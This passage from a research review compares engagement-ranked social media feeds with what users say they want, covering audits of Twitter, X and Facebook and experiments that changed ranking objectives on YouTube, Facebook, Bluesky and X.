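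An incomplete proxy can also help for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves utility near the starting point, provided the optimiser takes no more of the resource from the omitted attributes than necessary. In their recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are the most sensitive attributes at the starting point, the chronological feed, so the first steps increase utility. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop optimising or change the proxy. If the optimiser could keep the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable proxy would match true utility exactly, but the designers would have to know what they had omitted.

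Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the set of possible policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or look for approaches that don't maximise a reward at all. Another option is to choose a policy that performs acceptably under several possible rewards. To judge whether it has optimised a feed too far, a platform needs to estimate user value under both that feed and a reference feed. Researchers have begun to do this by asking users about the posts in each.

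## Audits comparing engagement-ranked feeds with what users say they want

An algorithm audit examines a system from outside by recording what it shows people and comparing that with an alternative. For a social media feed, the alternative is usually the chronological feed, which lists the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. This feed depends on whom users chose to follow but not on predicted engagement, so it can serve as the reference feed proposed in the previous section. Researchers can compare the content of the two feeds fairly easily, but they also have to ask users which one they value more.

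### The Twitter audit of February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed while covering the page so they couldn't read it. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

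For every tweet, participants rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and how they felt about each political side after reading it. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

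The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome in the chronological feed. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 SD moves the average to about the 68th percentile of the original distribution, and a shift of 0.06 SD moves it to about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
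| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and only one failed. The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, whereas the researchers had expected it to reduce those three emotions. They had reasoned that Twitter tests its algorithms for whether users come back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good.

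Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Users' stated preferences favour that feed only slightly overall, and for political tweets they favour the chronological one. The small overall gain must therefore come from the ranked feed's other tweets or from a different mix of subjects. If stated preference is taken as the true reward, then overall the ranked feed narrowly beats its reference, the chronological feed, but it does worse on politics, which is the pattern the previous section called reward hacking.

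Answering the same questions about twenty tweets is tedious and can lead to careless answers, so the researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks. Because tweets from both feeds appeared in random order, any remaining carelessness would probably make the difference between the feeds look smaller rather than create one. Participants may also have misjudged how angry an author was, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and got similar results. They could not use GPT-4 to check what users wanted, and because the question about this named the tweet's author, some participants may have judged the person rather than the tweet.

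### Re-ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each participant. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed does better on stated preference by construction, so the interesting results are its differences on other measures.

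Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. Users who got what they asked for would therefore have a calmer feed but hear less from people who disagree with them.

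The small pool of tweets may account for part of this. About half of the candidates were included because Twitter's algorithm had predicted that they would attract engagement, so a user who would welcome civil posts from the other side may have had none to choose from. The tie-breaking rule also matters, because if someone says yes to fourteen of twenty tweets, it decides which four to drop. When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to political opponents, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the re-ranked feeds.

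### Comparing users' values with the posts X promotes

Another way to measure what people want is to ask about their values in general and then check which posts express them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and stimulation. A browser extension collected each participant's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. The researchers then estimated how the values in a followed account's post affected its chance of reaching the For You feed. Because they looked only at posts from followed accounts, users' choices of whom to follow cannot explain the estimated effects.

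The method for scoring posts on 19 values comes from a separate paper, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts, and the raters often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means that both put the values in the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers call this a conservative measure, because most values score zero on most posts and one small change can reshuffle the order. They then trained a version of the language model GPT-4o on posts that raters agreed about, and adjusted its scores to each person using their answers to 25 calibration questions. The adjusted scores correlated with that person's own ratings at 0.334, which is higher than the correlation between two people's ratings but still far from precise.

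Random scoring errors would mostly weaken any relation between users' values and the feed, so they are unlikely to have produced the main result. Systematic errors are a greater worry. Caring and dependability, two of the values that X's algorithm demoted, are among the three on which raters disagreed most. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. This tendency could exaggerate how well the accounts people follow match their values. It is less likely to have made promoted posts match worse than the rest, since it affects both groups of posts.

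The main result is again a rank correlation, this time between how a participant ranks the values and how strongly the algorithm favours each one. Suppose a user ranks caring first, then tradition, achievement and stimulation, while the algorithm favours tradition most, then achievement, stimulation and caring. The correlation is −0.2 because the user's top value comes last in the algorithm's order, even though the other three are in the same order in both.

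Across all participants, the posts available from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with users' values. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.150 with users' values. People follow accounts that share their values, but the algorithm tends to pick the posts that match those values less well.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that engagement may favour individualistic values. The pattern on X was more mixed. X's algorithm most strongly promoted posts about tradition, rules and security, which Schwartz classes as collectivist "conservation" values. It demoted posts about caring and concern for others, but also posts about achievement and power.

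The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Both studies thus found misalignment for Democrats, but the Republican figure is close to zero and its sign is uncertain. Participants underestimated the misalignment. Their impressions of what the algorithm promoted correlated with their values at 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans. The party difference also matters for interpreting the Twitter audit, because 56 per cent of its participants were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 election survey.

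### Replies as a possible cause

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of the mismatch. They recorded what participants did on X in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected, and compared the values in the posts participants acted on with the participants' own values.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

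People like and repost posts that agree with their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of all likes, reposts and replies, but with the weights Twitter published in 2023, they would supply between half and two-thirds of the total weight. An algorithm that learns from replies may therefore show a user more posts she objects to, which draw more replies and lead it to show still more.

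The data behind this explanation are thin. The researchers had value scores for 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8 per cent) were replies, divided between two parties. They say a larger study must test the cause directly. They also offer another explanation for the party difference. The posts with the most engagement across X mostly express values closer to those of Republicans, so the algorithm might favour such posts even if Democrats never replied to them.

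In the study, likes and reposts were negatively correlated with disagreement, but Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the role of replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of posts designed to provoke anger. He added that X had since boosted this prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, which had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. He was in a position to know, but the article includes no data that outsiders could use to check his claim.

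### What happens before and after the snapshot

Both audits captured each feed at a single moment, after ranking had already affected the chronological feed. Users often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed, and creators learn to write what ranks well. If both feeds contain angrier posts because such posts rank well, the difference between the feeds understates ranking's effect on the whole platform.

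The effects on readers could also be smaller than they look. Participants in the Twitter audit reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps. Those experiments couldn't capture changes in what creators post, either.

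A snapshot of users' feeds cannot show whether replying to objectionable posts brings more of them. To test for this feedback loop, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or change how the algorithm treats replies for some of them. X has also replaced its ranking system since both audits, so their figures describe earlier versions of the feed.

### Quick choices and deliberate ones

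The audits show that engagement and stated preferences differ, but not why. One possible reason is that people choose quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people scrolling through a feed act on reflexes they would overrule if they stopped to think, and that an algorithm trained on their behaviour learns those reflexes.

In a laboratory experiment on prejudice and time pressure, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name suggesting the recommender's race and gender, so the names carried no information about the films. Participants in one condition had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, while those in the other had fifteen minutes. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own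 group, compared with 1.4 points for those who weren't rushed.

The result did not replicate in a second experiment with 753 white men. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 points when they were not, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Still, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on the unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm averaging over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But averaging can also turn a chance pattern in the training data into a consistent ranking, so this second result only weakly supports the theory.

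Their audit of Facebook is closer to real use. During video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated posts from the first 60 in their News Feed on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). On average, the algorithm gave higher positions to posts that users wanted to see more, but it also favoured posts by friends of the user's own race over equally rated posts by friends of other races. Posts by same-race friends in the lowest quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of other races in the next quarter up.

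The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting friends, where users report choosing more carefully. They found the same contrast in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims. This fits the theory, but the two tools differ in more than how carefully people use them. The researchers also used a different measure for suggested friends, asking how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted the suggestion.

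### How young adults explain the gap

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what young Americans engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

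The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news but then gave that kind of content one coin or none, and left out the four who showed no such gap. Because the final 20 participants were selected this way, their answers can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, but they do offer explanations for it. Participants thought that controversial posts attract reactions from people who don't want more of them, that platforms earn money from those reactions, and that the most opinionated users react most and so have the greatest influence on the ranking. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

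In the interview, each participant arranged a feed for a fictional person, such as a young activist or a young conservative. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did, and their top posts came from more reliable sources. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, unlike the one-sided feeds that Milli and colleagues obtained. Two participants deliberately built an engaging feed instead. One reasoned that a company would want people to stay as long as possible.

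### Which preferences should count

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because people give up nothing by answering, may not act as they say they will, and may answer to please the researcher. This argument is strongest when the behaviour involves a real sacrifice, such as paying for something, but a click in a free feed involves very little. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, object that a recommender predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences.

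*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want to read with recommendations based on what they would ideally want to read. People were more likely to choose the actual-preference recommendations and enjoyed them more. With the ideal-preference recommendations, they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The experiment clarifies the disagreement over which kind is better but doesn't settle it, because someone who thinks enjoyment matters most could reasonably prefer the actual-preference recommendations.

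Self-flattery is a serious objection to relying on stated preferences, but it does not explain all the audit results. Someone who wanted to look open-minded would be unlikely to ask researchers to remove posts from the other political side, yet many of Milli's participants in effect did so. In the study of X, people's stated values also predicted what they liked and reposted, so their answers were at least partly sincere, although reposting is public and may itself be a way to look good. Agan and colleagues asked 50 of their Facebook participants what the study was about, and none mentioned race, which makes it less likely that participants had adjusted their ratings to appear unprejudiced.

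Users' bias towards their own side is harder to dismiss, because it may be sincere. On Facebook, engagement ranking favoured users' own race or religion more than their stated preferences did. On Twitter, ranking by stated preferences cut out political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may regret a reflex against another race but stand by their dislike of the other party. If so, slowing users down would not produce a politically mixed feed, and designers who want one would need a reason beyond what each user asks for.

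The way researchers ask also affects the answer. Milli's participants judged single tweets for themselves, whereas Kim's arranged a whole feed for someone else, which encourages people to think about balance and what others ought to see. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* recommends asking people in advance and in the abstract, so that their answers don't repeat their automatic reactions while scrolling. However, people can flatter themselves more easily when they answer in the abstract, and someone still has to decide which posts fit their answers. Even after training in what each value means, raters in *Whose Values?* disagreed about whether a post saying that not all disabilities are visible expressed humility.

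## Experiments and platform changes that altered the ranking objective

An audit compares existing feeds, so it cannot show how people would respond if a platform ranked posts by a different objective. Platforms have changed their ranking objectives several times, and researchers have run experiments that gave randomly chosen users a different feed for weeks or months.

A feed may work against its user's own goals, for instance by keeping her up later than she intended. It may also harm third parties, as when she passes on a false rumour about someone or comes to despise people who vote differently. User value covers only what is good for the user, so optimising even a perfect measure of it could harm others. For example, a man who hates a minority might, on calm reflection, want a feed full of insults about it. Conversely, a change that protects other people can make the feed worse for its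 user.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In its early years YouTube recommended videos that people were likely to click. Creators attracted clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers who felt cheated soon left. In March 2012 the company began to favour suggestions that increased total viewing time, including time spent on later videos. It described the failure of the earlier approach that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a blog post for creators, and extended the change to search results in October.

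Counting later videos gave weight to future rewards, as a discount factor above zero does. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, recalled in a 2021 blog post that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as the company made the switch. The change would therefore have failed an A/B test judged on views.

Watch time is harder to increase with a misleading thumbnail than clicks are, but it doesn't distinguish a satisfied viewer from one who can't stop, the problem Kleinberg and colleagues model. Goodrow acknowledged that people may regret some of the time they spend watching, and YouTube later added satisfaction surveys.

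Another failure affected third parties as well as viewers. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses or making false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees had raised concerns about such videos while executives pursued a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Someone who watches a video about a fake cure to the end may be getting exactly what he wants, but his children may be harmed, and a better measure of his satisfaction wouldn't detect that harm. YouTube addressed the problem separately, by training models on human evaluators' judgements to find these videos and recommend them less.

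### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions". Until then it had relied heavily on signals such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Zuckerberg presented the change as serving users' own goals, citing research that contact with friends and family is good for people while passive reading and watching may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

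The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) drew on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. It also describes a commercial motive, since comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. Under the new point system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a 3 per cent chance of a significant comment counted as much as a 90 per cent chance of a like.

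People write long comments both to friends and to strangers who infuriate them. According to the leaked documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. A short A/B test misses this response by creators, and much of the damage was to public debate.

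Facebook revised the objective piece by piece. In spring 2020 it stopped using the likelihood of long reshare chains to boost civic and health posts. An internal memo reported that Zuckerberg would not support a broader change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the replacement metric, which the company had by then come to treat as a target.

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. Facebook later reduced that weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists had found that posts attracting the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. After the final cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

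Journalists chose these documents from a much larger set, and most describe changes without a control group. Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The documents are good evidence of what the weights were and what staff feared, but weaker evidence of how much the weights changed politics.

### Returning to a chronological feed

Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues tested an engagement objective directly by switching it off for some Facebook and Instagram users, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. The experiment, published in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw a chronological feed.

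In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, users given a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. Their feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the study detected no change in polarisation. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that ranking algorithms increase both engagement and exposure to uncivil content.

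A chronological feed isn't designed to serve anyone's goals, and it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Replacing the ranked feed with it therefore removes some harmful posts and brings in others. The result is evidence about only one alternative, and doesn't show whether a feed designed to reduce hostility would do better.

The comparison group is also disputed. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group was using. Part of the experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a safer algorithm than usual. This most directly affects the findings on misinformation, but it also makes it less certain that the null result on polarisation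 would hold in ordinary times.

The result may not apply to other platforms either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted their political opinions.

When people see fewer posts chosen by an algorithm, they may use the app less, which complicates estimates of harm to others. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) examined this on a TikTok-like platform in India. Toxic sharing fell more because users viewed fewer posts overall than because they became less likely to share toxic ones. If those users spend the saved time on another app, much of the harm may occur there instead.

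### A Bluesky feed that plays down extreme accounts

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the ranking without the company's help. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this feature to compare three ranking objectives in *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, published in Nature in 2026.

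Researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one feed for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and a "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of extreme users. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent probably doesn't apply to political posts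 alone. People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how hostile their network was to the other political side.

The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, which may have made its users less likely to resent other people. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more.

The two accounts of how the feed worked differ in a way that affects how surprising the drop in toxicity is. Kellogg Insight reports that the algorithm only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking overamplifies, without judging content. Northwestern University reports that it also lowered the probability of toxic posts and raised that of constructive dialogue. If Northwestern's account is right, the drop was partly a result of the algorithm's design, much as a feed ranked by stated preference does better on stated preference.

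The accounts also conflict on how users misjudged what others consider acceptable. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that people with the engagement-based feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that these users thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was. Kellogg Insight's version better fits Brady's explanation that users saw others arguing with toxic posters and inferred general disapproval.

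The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Brady takes this to mean that ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do, at least over two months. The result may also mean that the researchers' feed was less effective at raising engagement than a commercial one, which is tuned on the behaviour of millions of people. Users lost nothing when they left the researchers' feed, but this does not prove that Facebook or X could switch without a loss. Bluesky's users also lean to the left, so the results may not hold for a more mixed population.

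### Re-ranking divisive posts on other platforms

Facebook and X don't let outsiders replace their ranking algorithms, but a browser extension can reorder or remove posts on the user's screen after the platform has sent them.

Piccardi and colleagues used this technique on X to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. Scientific American reports that more than 1,200 volunteers took part for ten days before the 2024 election, and that those who saw fewer such posts grew warmer towards the other side. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that they also felt less angry and sad while using the feed. When the researchers instead increased the number of such posts, anger and sadness rose by similar amounts. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the post-experiment survey.

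Moving these posts had no measurable effect on how often people used X. Participants who saw fewer of them averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. This may be because hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, according to an exploratory analysis. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the experiment covered one platform for a short, unusually polarised period, and that requiring a browser plug-in may have skewed the sample.

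In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They chose two rankers themselves and three through a competition among researchers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds were unchanged. Their polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be with friends from the other party.

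| Ranker | What it did | Users | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | 1,391 | Not significant |
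| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | 1,444 | −0.044 |

The researchers pooled all five rankers, as they had planned before the experiment, and found a reduction of 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Part of it came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party.

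The effect is small, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, three of which changed significantly. Chance alone could fairly easily make one of ten outcomes significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and the effect found by Piccardi and colleagues was similar, at 2.1 points. A chronological feed, which isn't designed to reduce hostility, could easily have had a smaller effect than this.

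Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X had been successfully maximising time on the site, outsiders pursuing another goal should not have been able to raise it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may not always face a trade-off between profit and social benefit. Some changes to a proxy may therefore not reduce profit, though A/B tests that compare only small changes in existing weights might never reveal them.

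Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks, with the combined score for good and bad experiences falling by 0.038 SD. Most of the fall came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Add News made the feed less pleasant to read even though it reduced polarisation the most. Both rankers added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts they may have valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarisation without a significant loss on this score, so doing this need not make the feed less pleasant.

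The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Creators also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. The Facebook documents support the idea that creators respond to ranking changes, but creators could also learn to imitate the qualities that raise a post's ranking.

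### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in the summer of 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded participants' normal behaviour for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without notifying them.

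The extension used a model trained on human ratings of online comments. It hid anything that the model predicted at least three in ten raters would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7 per cent of what participants would have seen on their computers and lowered the average toxicity score by 73 per cent.

A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9 per cent, and time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes. The drop of 0.35 minutes on Twitter was too small to distinguish from zero, which is consistent with the results on X in the other two extension experiments. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so if the estimates are taken at face value, most of the lost time moved to those sites.

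Hiding toxic posts also reduced the average toxicity of what participants wrote, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. A company has little commercial reason to make this change if it loses advertising views on its own site while other people get much of the benefit.

Users who engage less are not necessarily worse off, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts that varied in toxicity. Participants could open the comment sections but earned nothing for doing so. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task, reasoning that people demand more to read what they dislike.

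People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points, or 18 per cent, more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they found it less entertaining. Swearing without hatred did not significantly change the price they asked, and they found posts with it more entertaining than the neutral versions. Clicks on the comments therefore reflected different reactions to the two kinds of post.

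The evidence on welfare is only suggestive. The abstract of the May 2026 revision of *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* keeps the results on engagement and curiosity but no longer mentions welfare. The field experiment also hid nothing from its control group, so it did not test whether removing 7 per cent of any feed would make it less engaging, whatever the posts contained. The researchers answer that their extension barely changed the mix of topics, and that an earlier experiment on Facebook altered what people saw without affecting time spent.

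*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some had toxic posts hidden for six weeks, others had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and others saw their normal feed. Participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after.

Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, while hiding posts at random had no effect. Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression scores by 1 point on a 27-point scale. The effect was similar during and outside the election campaign, and was still present six weeks after the treatment ended.

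The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale also rose, by 12 percentage points. That is a large rise for a 0.15 SD shift in the average, which would move at most about 6 per cent of people across any one cutoff if scores followed a bell curve. Even allowing for two scales, the 12-point figure may exaggerate how many people became noticeably worse.

The researchers think hiding posts cut people off from those around them. People can learn news of a cousin even from a rude post. Loneliness increased by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The harm was 0.17 SD among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD among heavy Twitter users, but only 0.01 SD among heavy Reddit users, who mostly read discussions between strangers. Participants also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer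 people behaving badly.

With 664 participants, differences between subgroups are uncertain, and one experiment should not settle the question. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, although their rankers mostly moved or replaced posts. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that what users dislike in single posts is bad for them overall. A toxic post may be unpleasant to read but part of a conversation that someone would miss.

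Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, because strong evidence links online hatred to violence against minorities. They suggest putting warning labels on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. Both options are meant to preserve the benefit to third parties while burdening the user less.

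### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let each user decide what the ranking should favour, whereas researchers made that choice in the experiments described above. Their system still ranks posts by a weighted sum, but it replaces predicted actions with the 19 values in Schwartz's list. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A negative weight lowers the ranking of posts that express that value. If someone gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post that scores 1 for tradition ties with one that scores 4 for security.

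In a first experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then collected around 270 posts from each person's feed and made two versions, one with the top 20 posts by X's ranking and the other with the top 20 by one of that person's most important values. Participants correctly picked the feed that contained more of the value in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was about 90 per cent for caring but only 47 per cent for avoiding upsetting others, which was not distinguishable from chance.

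In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could adjust one value, others two to five, and others all 19. They recognised their feed in 72.6 per cent of trials if they had changed one slider and in 61.5 per cent if they had changed more. Sliders beyond the second made little difference. Most people who could adjust all 19 chose weights that broadly matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39.

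Feeds ranked by users' chosen values had almost no relation to X's ranking of the same posts, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The figure is limited evidence for that, because it means only that X's ranking of these posts was about as close to users' chosen values as a random shuffle would be. X's algorithm had also already selected the posts from a much larger pool, so the comparison covers only the last stage of its selection.

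Both experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for. A control with no visible effect would be useless, but a user can recognise a feed and still find it dull. Neither experiment had people use the value-ranked feed for weeks or measured whether it improved their mood, sleep or opinion of their neighbours. A user could also choose weights that suit her but make her more hostile to others.

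The designer has to judge which values to include. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines six existing lists into a library of 78 values for re-ranking X feeds. In an experiment with 257 people, those who could use the whole library described what they wanted more precisely than those limited to a single list. The library leaves out values that describe a whole feed rather than a single post, such as diversity of content, because a system that scores posts one at a time cannot rank by them.

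## Rewards built from surveys, user controls and delayed outcomes

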